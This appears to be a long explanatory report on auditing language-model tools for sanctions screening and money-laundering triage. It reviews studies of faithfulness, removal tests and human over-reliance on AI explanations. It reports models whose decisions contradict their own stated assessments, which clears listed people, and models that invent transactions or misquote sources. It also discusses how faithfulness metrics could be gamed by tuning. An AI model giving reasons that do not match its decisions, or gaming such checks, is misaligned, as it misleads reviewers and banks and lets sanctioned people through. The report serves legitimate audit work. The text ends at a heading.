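In 17 of Qwen's 24 misses, its own assessments warranted escalation. It usually rated the name a variant and the date compatible, but discounted the alert. A reviewer who read only the reason would find a correct analysis and could assume that the decision was correct too. The Keller justification has the same fault, because it mentions the acquittal and the birth year but the score stays at 0.72.

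These cases barely affect the overall figures. Across all alerts, the models' decisions followed their own assessments in 98.6% to 100% of cases. But 17 alerts are only 0.2% of 7,383, so a model with 99.8% agreement could still clear 17 listed people in this way. The average also includes many alerts on innocent customers, where the model correctly finds a conflict and discounts the alert. Among the alerts that should be escalated according to the tool's own assessments, a bank needs to know how many the tool discounts.

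Huyut doesn't explain why Qwen contradicted itself, but Wang (2026) found similar contradictions in poker. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang had models write down their estimated chance of winning, the rule for using it, and their decision. In about a third of the errors that Wang could interpret, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a plausible estimate and the right rule but announced a decision that broke the rule. Instructing it to apply the rule mechanically cut such decisions from 13.9% to 6.8% of all its decisions. A stricter prompt might also help in screening. However, nearly all of Haiku's contradictory decisions were too cautious, while these 17 of Qwen's let listed people through.

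In computer programming, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that even strong models sometimes give explanations that argue against their own verdicts.

In DeepSeek's and Gemma's misses, by contrast, the decisions followed from wrong assessments. Of the 21 people DeepSeek missed, 20 had a minor date discrepancy, which it usually called a conflict although the policy rules that out. Gemma mostly treated reordered or mistyped names as different names. A check that only compares the assessments with the decision would pass all of these cases.

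Even if the reason and the decision always agree, the model may not have based the decision on the reason. It could decide to discount an alert and then fill in the other fields to match. An auditor could test this by changing only the customer's date of birth, so that a conflict becomes a match, and rerunning the alert.

The counts may not carry over to a real bank, because a program generated the name variants, and real customers' names and typing errors will differ. The models were also of moderate size, with reasoning disabled, and judged each alert separately. Larger models or models that reason before answering may do better. The counts are also too small to rank the three models reliably. But the 17 contradictions show that a correct reason can accompany a wrong decision, and a bank can check for the same fault in any tool that returns the reason and the decision in separate fields.

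### Comparison with a larger matching test

DeepSeek's trouble with dates also appears in a much larger dataset, *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026), which contains 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar sources, each labelled by whether the two records describe the same person, company or other entity. The paper found that language models tended to treat small errors, such as a date that was off by one, as proof that the records described different entities. The models also did poorly when the same name appeared in two scripts. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) found a related weakness in an older Qwen model, which recognised 35.1% of matching pairs of Marathi names written in Latin script but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script normally used for Marathi.

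The best language model in the larger test, GPT-4o, scored 99.0% on F1, a measure that combines false matches with missed ones. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher scored 91.3%. It gave a match score of 0.98 to two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list, although they had different identity numbers and fathers. The models did better mainly by avoiding false matches like this one. But the rule-based matcher missed 0.6% of true matches, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 with the standard prompt. A missed match is the more serious error in sanctions screening, so a higher F1 score does not necessarily make a tool safer.

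The two studies also measure different things. Smith and colleagues asked their models whether two records match, without giving them a bank policy that weighs one kind of error more heavily. The models returned a classification and a short explanation, but the researchers did not measure whether these agreed, so their results cannot show how common Qwen's fault is.

### Checks before anyone reads the file

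Huyut proposes that a program compare the dates and the model judge only the name. The model could clear a customer on the name alone only if it was confident and the name was not a near-transliteration. Another program would compare the model's assessments with its decision and escalate any alert where they disagreed.

Huyut did not test this combination, but the table of misses gives a rough idea of its potential effect. Correct date comparisons would probably have caught 18 of DeepSeek's misses and six each of Qwen's and Gemma's. The consistency check would have caught 17 more of Qwen's. That would leave three misses for DeepSeek, one for Qwen and 11 for Gemma, all involving names. The models might judge names differently under a new prompt, so the real numbers could be higher or lower.

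For Qwen, the consistency check alone would have reduced the misses from 24 to seven, or 0.6% of the listed people. The upper bound on the difference from the date rule would then be about 1.3 points, within the safety test's two-point margin. If at most 1.4% of all alerts contained a contradiction, the check would have escalated no more than about 90 innocent customers beyond the 86 Qwen had already escalated, and the total would still be well below the date rule's 298. These calculations use the same data that revealed the fault, so a bank would have to confirm them on new alerts.

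The check depends on having separate fields for the assessments and the decision. In Wang's poker study, a program that guessed Haiku's intended move from its free text found a mismatch with the actual move in 26.4% of cases. When the program read the move from an explicit label instead, the figure was 0.7%. Most of the apparent mismatches were errors by the program, which picked up moves that Haiku had mentioned only in passing. A bank that searches written reasons for phrases such as "likely match" could get many false alarms in the same way, so it should require its vendor to supply the separate fields.

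A second model can catch some of the wrong assessments that a consistency check misses. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes such a system for merging duplicate records in its own database. One model proposes a decision, and another looks for reasons to distrust it. If they disagree, a person decides. In one case the first model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician because the name, birth month and ethnicity matched. The second flagged that the records placed him in the delegations of two different provinces, so the pair went to a person.

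OpenSanctions gives no error rates for this system, but it reports that models have struggled to recognise that a defence minister can later become prime minister. Two models with the same weakness will agree on the wrong answer, so a second model is a poor substitute for a program that compares dates.

### Reviewing discounts instead of escalations

Gemma's remaining errors would still need a human reviewer, and Huyut argues that a bank should draw its review sample from the alerts the tool discounts. Banks can easily sample the escalated alerts instead, but a second-level investigator reads those anyway, and a mistaken escalation mainly wastes time. Nobody looks again at a discounted alert, and if the customer really is the listed person, the bank breaches sanctions. The placement of human review will also matter under an EU rule that, from July 2027, requires meaningful human intervention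 in certain automated due diligence decisions.

The separate fields help direct this review. Gemma cleared roughly 1,660 customers who had raised a fuzzy-matching alert, and 17 (about 1%) were listed people. It cleared only about 300 on the name alone, but 11 of these (nearly 4%) were listed people. If a program already handles the dates, reviewers can concentrate on the alerts cleared by name. Both percentages would be far lower in a real bank, because listed people made up almost a tenth of Huyut's customers.

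Human analysts make the same mistakes, and their written reasons can hide these mistakes for years. OFAC (2021), the US Treasury's sanctions office, describes a person on its sanctions list who opened two accounts at TD Bank in 2016. The bank's software raised an alert the next day. A reviewer dismissed it, writing that there was "no match on full name DOB and geographical location", although the first name, last name and date of birth all matched the list. The bank's procedures required such alerts to be escalated. Reviewers dismissed three more alerts for similar reasons, and the bank blocked the accounts only in 2020, after a fifth alert.

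The first reviewer's decision was consistent with the stated reason, so a consistency check would have missed the error. A program that compared the two dates of birth would have shown immediately that the note was wrong. A second person who sampled discounted alerts and opened the list entry could also have found the error years before the bank did.

Reviewing cleared alerts cannot catch a listed person who never raised one. Fuzzy matching missed 83 of Huyut's 1,200 listed people, more than three times as many as Qwen wrongly cleared. It found only 69% of those whose Arabic names had a Turkish spelling, and adding embeddings raised this to 74%.

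OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the British office that enforces financial sanctions, describes a sanctioned customer who opened a Bank of Scotland account in 2023. The customer's passport spelled the name differently from the sanctions list, and the bank's sanctions screening raised no alert. Two weeks later, a review for politically exposed persons identified the customer as someone who had been under sanctions. The reviewer concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted the sanctions, when only the EU had, and did not escalate the case. Another £75,000 reached the account before the bank restricted it four days later, and OFSI fined the bank £160,000.

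## A money-laundering triage system built to be checked

A bank's monitoring software raises a money-laundering alert when transactions fit a suspicious pattern, such as structuring, where someone splits a large sum of cash into deposits small enough to avoid a reporting threshold. There is no list entry for a program to compare with the customer, and an analyst has to decide whether the pattern has an innocent explanation. Banks call this first sorting of alerts triage. Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, quote estimates that 95% to 98% of alerts can be false alarms.

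In April 2026 a research team published a triage system that takes Huyut's separate fields much further. A language model has to tie its justification to numbered items of evidence, a program checks the references and figures, and the system reruns the model on altered evidence. It is one of the few published designs that test both whether the evidence supports the justification and whether the model's output depends on that evidence. However, several of its scores measure something narrower than their names suggest.

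### The evidence bundle and the required output

For each alert, the system gathers a bundle of evidence: policy texts, the customer's record, the trigger for the alert, the relevant transactions and similar past cases. Every item has a stable identifier, such as e_T3. A quota for each type of evidence stops transactions from crowding out everything else, and filters remove records that the analyst has no permission to see. The model may cite only items in the bundle, and it has to return:

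- a decision (dismiss, monitor or escalate) and a level of confidence;
- a short justification with the identifiers of the items it cites;
- the evidence that supports the decision and, separately, the evidence that contradicts it or is missing;
- the unknowns, meaning facts that the bundle leaves open;
- recommended next steps.

In the Keller file, this form would have had fields for the acquittal and the birth year. A reviewer could have compared an empty field with the bundle and seen the omission at once. But the citation rule requires only one reference per paragraph, so a paragraph could cite the trigger in its first sentence and then add unsupported claims.

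A model may also leave the field for contrary evidence empty when it shouldn't. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges under-use verdicts such as "not enough information" and "conflicting", even when the instructions allow those verdicts. The triage developers planned to test this by giving the model incomplete or conflicting bundles, but they published no figures from that test, and none of their reported scores measures completeness.

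*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a stricter rule that would suit screening. The model decides whether the medical documentation supports each item on a bill. If it finds support or a contradiction but cannot supply a passage as evidence, the program changes the verdict to "incomplete". Under this rule, a tool that called Keller a convicted fraudster would have to show the reviewer the source passage, which mentions only a charge.

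### The verifier and the reruns

After the triage model fills in the form, a program called the verifier looks up each cited identifier in the bundle and compares the amounts, dates, thresholds and order of events with the evidence. If it finds an invented citation or a wrong total, it sends the model a specific correction, and the model tries again.

The counterfactual checks then change the evidence. In one kind, the model proposes a small, realistic edit that should reverse the decision, such as removing a structuring pattern or lowering a counterparty's risk rating. A separate validator must confirm that the edit matters. The validator can be rules that approximate bank policy, a small scoring model trained on labelled alerts, or both. The system also reruns the language model and accepts the edit only if the new justification fits the changed facts.

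The other kind is a removal test, in which the system removes or replaces an important cited item. If the model keeps relying on evidence it no longer has, its original citation did not reflect actual use of that evidence.

### Triage scores and the data behind them

The developers compared their system with a rule-based threshold, two conventional machine-learning models and two simpler versions of their own design. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are truly suspicious, and recall is the share of suspicious alerts that the method escalates. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall, with 1 as a perfect score. The last column shows the workload implied by precision and recall.

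| Method | PR-AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Innocent alerts escalated per 100 suspicious alerts in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with a threshold | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 355 |
| Model using summary features | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 91 |
| Model using the transaction network | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 83 |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 134 |
| Language model with retrieval | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 76 |
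| Retrieval and counterfactual checks | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 67 |

The language model alone did worse than both machine-learning models, and adding retrieval produced most of its improvement. The full system sends far fewer innocent customers to an investigator than the rule does, but it misses slightly more suspicious alerts, 25 in 100 compared with 22 for the rule.

These results come from synthetic data, and the paper does not name the language models or give margins of error. Its main dataset is SynthAML, which Jensen and colleagues generated from the records of a Danish bank. It includes the date and outcome of each alert, and the time, direction, type and standardised size of each transaction, but no customer profiles, counterparties or policies. The triage developers therefore wrote short policy texts and generated notes on past cases from the data. They also used AMLSim, a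 simulator that plants known laundering patterns among ordinary transactions. A policy text that describes a planted pattern will probably fit the evidence better than a real bank's policy fits its customers.

The paper doesn't specify which dataset produced the table, and the baselines look too good for SynthAML alone. About 17% of SynthAML's alerts are suspicious. At that rate, the model using summary features would have escalated 66% of suspicious alerts and about 19% of innocent ones. Such a classifier ranks a suspicious alert above an innocent one about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. Jensen and colleagues' best model reached only 64% on the synthetic data. They had not tuned their models, which may explain part of the gap. The rest could come from AMLSim or from evidence the developers constructed, neither of which a bank would have.

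The test period is also imprecise. The developers sorted alerts by date and tested on the latest 20%, but SynthAML's dates are random within each quarter. Jensen and colleagues warn researchers to split the data only at the start of a quarter.

### What the scores for the justifications measure

The justifications improved at each stage:

| Score | Model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and counterfactual checks |
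|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Flip rate | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness under removal | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Numerical inconsistency (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Invented policy (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

**Citation validity** is the share of cited identifiers that exist in the bundle. When used alone, the model saw only a summary of the alert and some transactions, so much of the rise from 0.62 to 0.96 may come from giving it the list of identifiers. The remaining invalid citations are odd, because a program can look up an identifier without error and the verifier is supposed to reject invented ones. Perhaps the repair loop stops after a few attempts. A bank could reach 1.00 by blocking any justification that still contains an unknown identifier.

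Even a perfect score would mean little because it measures only whether the cited items exist, as does the 0% hallucination rate in Taktile's benchmark. "Convicted of fraud [D1][D4]" would score 1.00 if D1 and D4 existed, whether or not they supported the claim. Chaughule and colleagues add that a regulation can exist without applying to the case, and that larger models did not solve this problem.

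**Evidence support** is the share of sentences in the justification whose names and figures appear in the items they cite. Like a search for dates alone, this check would pass a sentence that turns Keller's charge into a conviction or swaps the sender and recipient of a payment. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a better approach, in which a program compares exact claims, such as amounts, with the stored values, and a separate model call judges claims that need interpretation. The model call receives only the claim and the cited content, so a persuasive justification cannot influence the verdict. It can still make the same mistakes as other automatic support checkers.

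A per-sentence score also makes the files look more accurate than they are. At a score of 0.88, a five-sentence justification has a 47% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence (1 − 0.88⁵), if errors are independent. In practice errors often cluster, which would lower that figure. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) measured error rates per claim and per response for 18 configurations of financial agents, counting claims that had no basis in the agent's record and were refuted by outside sources. Such claims made up no more than 2.38% of all claims in any configuration, but the share of responses with at least one ranged from 0.9% to 47.0%. An auditor should ask for the share of files with an error as well as the share of sentences with one.

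**Flip rate** is the share of alerts for which the system finds a small edit that changes the validator's result by more than a set threshold. It measures agreement between the language model and the validator. Suppose the language model escalates a customer because of nationality but cites structuring. Removing the structuring pattern would lower the validator's score and count as a valid flip, even if the language model would still escalate the customer. To test whether the language model relied on the pattern it cited, an auditor has to record whether its own decision changes after the edit.

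**Faithfulness under removal** comes closest to measuring causal reliance. The system removes a critical cited item and reruns the model. The score depends on whether the model stops citing the item and adjusts its justification or decision "in the expected direction". The paper doesn't explain who sets the expected direction or how the two conditions combine into one number. It refers readers to section 4.7 for the protocol, but section 4 ends at 4.6.

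The condition about citations is also easy to meet. The removed item's identifier is no longer in the bundle, so the verifier should reject any justification that still cites it. A model could therefore meet this condition without having used the item.

Evidence from legal questions suggests that models can often name a rule without using it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts of a case the same and replaced the legal authority with an unrelated one. For example, they asked a model whether a prison had violated the right to private life, then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. The seven models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, because the prompt required it. Their verdicts changed with the authority in only 30.0% to 76.7% of cases on two of the benchmarks, drawn from the European Court of Human Rights and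 the US Supreme Court.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate neither article. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also selected cases where the correct answers differed. As a second control, they reworded the question without changing its meaning. On the human rights cases, rewording alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, compared with 31.0% to 58.6% when they swapped the authority. The published triage scores have no such baseline. The developers planned to measure how often irrelevant changes left the decision unchanged but reported no result, so some of the changes after removal may reflect instability.

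### Is the system graded on its own filter?

The counterfactual checks raised the flip rate from 0.41 to 0.58. But the full system uses the validator to accept or reject its proposed edits, and the flip rate then counts how often the validator accepts one. The version without checks doesn't use the validator to select edits. If one proposed edit has a 41% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of two independent edits is accepted is 65% (1 − 0.59²). Extra attempts could therefore account for the whole gain, even if the justifications were no more faithful.

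The same doubt applies, less certainly, to the rise in faithfulness under removal from 0.57 to 0.76. The system runs removal tests as part of its normal work, and the developers also use removal tests to score it. They do not report reserving any kinds of removal for scoring alone.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a removal score can be badly misleading. They studied explanations that highlight the most important words in a text, which are commonly scored by how far the model's confidence falls when those words are deleted. The researchers added a component that detected texts with missing words and lowered the model's confidence on them. On film reviews, this raised one method's score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the highlighted words or the model's predictions on ordinary reviews.

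The triage system has no such component, but a vendor that repeatedly tunes a model to pass removal tests could end up with one that reacts to gaps in the bundle regardless of what the missing item contained.

This objection does not apply to all the gains. Numerical errors halved, and F1, which the developers scored against the labels in the data, rose from 0.59 to 0.62. It is unclear why the decisions improved, because the checks run after the model has decided and the paper describes no step in which a failed check changes the decision. If the validator was a scoring model trained on labelled alerts, its feedback could also have given the model information from those alerts.

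A cleaner evaluation would filter with one test and score with another. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, did this for citations in long documents. For each sentence in an answer, their method samples ten sets of citations and selects the set *E* with the highest value of

log P(sentence | only *E*) − log P(sentence | everything except *E*).

This favours passages that are both sufficient and necessary for the model to produce the sentence. The researchers then had GPT-4o judge whether the cited passages supported the sentences. The combined score for citation precision and recall rose from 73.8 to 77.5, and to 79.1 when they also trained the model on the selected citations. Choosing citations by causal reliance improved source support, even though the selection had not measured support directly. A triage vendor could similarly filter with removal tests and let outsiders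 score the system using factual edits it has never encountered.

### A removal test by hand

Tomas Lind is an invented market trader whose bank has received an alert about cash deposits. The bundle contains:

- P1, a policy to escalate repeated cash deposits just under €10,000 unless the customer's business explains them;
- C1, a customer record that gives Lind's expected cash takings as €4,000 a month;
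- T1, a transaction list with four cash deposits of €9,500 in nine days;
- A1, the alert trigger, which reads "4 cash deposits, €9,500 each, 9 days";
- N1, a note that Lind has changed his address.

The tool escalates the alert and writes: "Four cash deposits of €9,500 in nine days [T1] fit the structuring policy [P1] and far exceed expected takings [C1]. Unknown: the source of the cash." An auditor writes down what should happen after each change and then runs every version 20 times. These are invented results:

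| Change to the bundle | Runs that escalate |
|---|---|
| None | 19 of 20 |
| Remove N1, as a control | 19 of 20 |
| Remove T1 | 19 of 20 |
| Remove A1 | 19 of 20 |
| Remove T1 and A1 | 4 of 20 |
| Change €9,500 to €950 in T1 and A1 | 1 of 20 |

Removing T1 has an effect of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 because A1 reports the same deposits, so the bank still has good reason to escalate. The correct response is to keep the decision and cite A1 instead. Removing both has an effect of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, which shows that the decision depends on the deposits. A test that removed only T1 would wrongly classify the citation as decorative.

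The edit to €950 is a useful further check because the bundle still looks normal with small deposits, and the policy gives a clear expected result. A bundle with neither T1 nor A1 contains an alert with no stated cause, and the model may respond to the missing cause. When making the edit, the auditor also has to change any other item from which the model could recover the old amount, such as a monthly cash total.

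In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often copies of a fact hide a model's dependence on it in long documents such as financial reports. They tested four models on questions whose answer appeared in more than one place. The models kept 76% to 94% of their correct answers when only the passage marked as the source was masked, but 20% to 53% when every known copy was masked. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, a test on one passage would have missed that the answer depended on the fact. These shares are uncertain because each model had only 25 to 32 correct answers. Copies are routine in transaction monitoring because the software generates the trigger from the transactions.

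Finding all the copies is harder than removing them. An automatic method from Yuan and colleagues found only about half of the pages with copies. Masking what it found still closed 78% of the gap between masking one passage and masking every known copy. A simple search for the same figures found more, but it also removed a lot of unrelated text. In a short bundle such as Lind's, a person can check the items directly.

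An auditor can't tell from these runs whether the model originally read the amount in T1 or A1. The auditor could instead divide the credit with Shapley values, which average each document's effect over every order in which the documents could be added. Whichever of T1 and A1 comes first adds 0.75 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.375. An auditor could take these scores to mean that both documents matter moderately, when either one is enough. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also warns that the calculation is feasible only for a few documents and assumes that they are independent.

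If the trigger includes a risk score, that score could be another influence that the trigger hides. Chaughule and colleagues report that the judge in the Bitcoin pipeline followed its score even when readable evidence contradicted it. An auditor who removes documents but leaves the score in place may see no change and wrongly attribute this to the copies, so the score needs a separate test.

A tool that searches in several steps needs a further precaution, because a document found early can influence later searches. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a method that deletes one document from one search's results and reruns the agent from that point, with the earlier steps unchanged. Any later difference counts as an effect of that document if repeated runs with nothing removed give the same result.

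### Other systems for compliance narratives

Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a system for the next stage, when a bank drafts a suspicious activity report for the authorities. Separate agents look for different types of crime, another agent writes the narrative, and a validation agent checks the narrative's amounts, dates, places and customer identities against the original data. Investigators then edit the draft. The researchers built these checks after language models without them invented transactions and interactions in complicated cases.

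The factual checks resemble the triage verifier, but Naik and colleagues do not report how many errors the checks caught or missed. The triage paper, despite its gaps, does report rates of wrong figures and invented policies. Naik and colleagues instead rely on ratings by six investigators on a scale from 1 to 5. The drafts averaged 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper divides these scores by five, and its conclusion describes the drafts as 70% complete and the time saving as around 61%. But a rating of 3.06 is barely above the middle of the scale, and it does not measure time saved.

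Neither system ties its text directly to a score from a conventional fraud model. *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) does this with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that divides a model's score among its inputs. A report may call a transaction suspicious only if its contribution to the score exceeds a threshold. Such a rule would stop a language model from calling a payment suspicious when it had little effect on the fraud score. A large contribution would still not prove that the customer was trying to hide money, so a claim about intent would need separate evidence.

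## Whether written reasons help human reviewers catch errors

Screening tools, like Naik and colleagues' system, usually rely on a person to read the text and notice errors. Experiments with other kinds of AI advice suggest that people notice errors when the evidence is in front of them and quick to check, but that a written reason alone often doesn't help. Most participants were members of the public doing short paid tasks, so trained analysts may do better.

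### Errors in credit decisions

The largest of these experiments comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 British adults five invented credit applications. Participants saw the applicant's details, an algorithm's decision and an explanation, and had to accept or challenge the decision. They earned money for each correct answer. The algorithm was wrong about three applicants:

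- It rejected one because of a debt collection account that, according to the applicant's profile, did not exist.
- It rejected another, who earned £180,000 a year, because of past debt collection alone.
- It rejected a third without considering an income of £280,000.

The researchers tested four kinds of explanation. For three of them, these are the shares of participants who challenged each wrong decision:

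| Error | List of available data | Factors used and their importance | The same, plus the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | 36% | 31% |

The explanations in the last two columns differ only in whether they include the decision rule. The algorithm had applied this rule, so the explanation that included it was faithful, but it made people worse at noticing bad decisions. It did not change how they judged the two correct decisions. Of the people who learned how the algorithm worked, 76% to 78% were also confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 72% of those who saw only the list of data.

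Belton and colleagues suggest that participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule was sound. This is a guess, because they did not design the experiment to test it, and each kind of error appeared in only one application. But a reviewer could plausibly misread the Keller file this way. On seeing "high risk, convicted of fraud", the reviewer may ask whether a conviction justifies a score of 0.72, which it does, without checking whether a court convicted her.

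Participants found the false data easily because the applicant's profile was on the same screen as the explanation. In Keller's file, the reviewer has to open D1 to see the fact that contradicts the justification.

### The cost of checking

Earlier experiments had already raised doubts about whether explanations help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments in which about 100 people per condition judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer did not improve accuracy, which was 88%. These explanations helped when the AI was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong. Accepting an AI's wrong advice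 is called over-reliance.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a reason for such results. A person who gets advice from an AI can accept it, check it, or do the whole task again. An explanation improves the decision only if it makes checking the answer take less effort than redoing the task. The paper's main example is a maze. A person may have to search the whole maze to find out whether it has a way through, but if the AI draws its path, the person only has to follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall. The person can then keep the AI's correct answers and redo only the wrong ones.

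Even a poor AI can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a person classifies 80% of images correctly and the AI only 10%, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. Together they classify 10% + 90% × 80% = 82% correctly.

Fok and Weld compared this theory with 29 tasks from published studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one on fraud detection, the two together did not do better than either alone. In the remaining three they did, but showing people the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation had the same effect. The theory fits these results well, although Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification.

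They conclude that for a single decision, whether a person can check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful. The FCA experiment fits this view, because the decision rule was accurate but didn't help anyone judge whether an applicant would repay. An auditor still needs faithful explanations to predict how a tool will behave on other files.

### Quotations, links and free text

A quoted passage is enough to check some answers but not others. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source. A reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, the reader can easily miss the damning conclusion.

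Whether prosecutors charged a Marta Keller is a question of the Einstein kind. Whether the customer is high-risk is more like the film review, because an accurate quotation about the charge can hide the acquittal. The argument applies to the usual forms of justification as follows:

| What the reviewer sees | What a check requires | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quoted passage from D1 | Reading a sentence | D1 reports a charge, not a conviction | The acquittal in D2, and the context of the quotation |
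| A link to D1 | Opening the article and finding the passage | The same error, plus details that may identify the person | The acquittal in D2 |
| A reason without a source | Searching for the evidence again | Contradictions within the text | Most factual errors and omissions |

The time a check takes also affects whether a busy reviewer does it. If a claim has probability *p* of being wrong, and a missed error would later take the reviewer time *L* to fix, a check that would catch the error saves time on average when it takes less than *pL*. Suppose one claim in twenty is wrong and a missed error leads to 30 minutes of rework. Then *pL* is 90 seconds, so it is worth spending ten seconds reading a quotation but not five minutes reading an article. A missed error may harm the bank and the customer far more than the reviewer, but the reviewer will decide based on their own time unless the bank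 changes their incentives.

Quotations need their own check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Their complaints included five about misquoted or invented passages. In one case, the AI misquoted an author and then criticised them for the misquoted claim. In another, it compared sentences from different parts of a paper that described different stages of a process. Hirsch and colleagues' word-for-word check would catch misquotations, but the reviewer also needs to see the surrounding sentences to catch quotations taken out of context.

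### When explanations reduce over-reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the cost argument directly in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four possible exits from a maze was correct, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze.

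The highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance. When the researchers instead wrote the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. The written directions contained the same information, but comparing them with the maze took more work.

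When the program changed the colour of the path where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. People can evidently check an AI's work if the error is obvious or the reward is worth the effort.

Explanations were unusually easy to check in the mazes, however, because the AI's path visibly crossed a wall whenever it was wrong, so a careful reader could always find the mistake. A screening justification that omits an acquittal contains no visible sign of the error. The change of colour also required a program that had already located the error. A screening tool can similarly flag conflicting birth dates or a quotation missing from its source, but not every misreading of a court report.

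### Citations that people don't open

Citations are meant to make answers easier to check, but their presence alone can also persuade readers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

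In Ding and colleagues' study, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. They conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, a citation adds 0.39 points and a random one loses 0.27 of that, leaving a gain of about 0.13 over no citation. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The study does show that relevant citations increase trust, and that five do no more than one.

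Participants rarely checked the citations, hovering over one to see its web address for 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Those who did trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. Seeing an irrelevant address did not noticeably lower their trust in later answers. If reviewers behave the same way, finding one bad citation in Keller's file may not make them more careful with the next customer.

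Results are better in studies where people used sources to look for errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with 16 people who answered factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. In their first attempts, they accepted 9 of 13 wrong answers and were about as confident in them as in the correct answers they accepted. Over the whole study, participants overcame a wrong answer 11 times, and had checked sources in 7 of those cases. In a larger follow-up experiment, sources reduced over-reliance, although participants clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had selected links to accurate pages, so part of the benefit may have come from the names of the sites. If so, a screening tool that cites a reputable newspaper for a claim the newspaper never made would make reviewers more likely to accept the claim.

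*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) also reports that citations to the steps of a data analysis led people to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than they did without an explanation.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made sources easier to reach by putting them in the same window as the AI's verdict. They gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, with two documents for each claim. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or call for more research. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim.

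| Condition | Opened all the evidence | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| With reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| With reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

Written explanations clearly led people to open less of the evidence. The differences in how often they used the AI's verdicts were not statistically significant, so people who read less did not do measurably worse. Some participants used the explanations to find flaws in the AI's logic.

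Every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much that access helped people judge the AI, although Warren and colleagues credit it for their ability to do so. Participants could open the documents with one click, yet they still used more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts. Some also treated statistics as a sign of a reputable source, although the researchers had hidden where the documents came from.

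### Professionals and a biased tool

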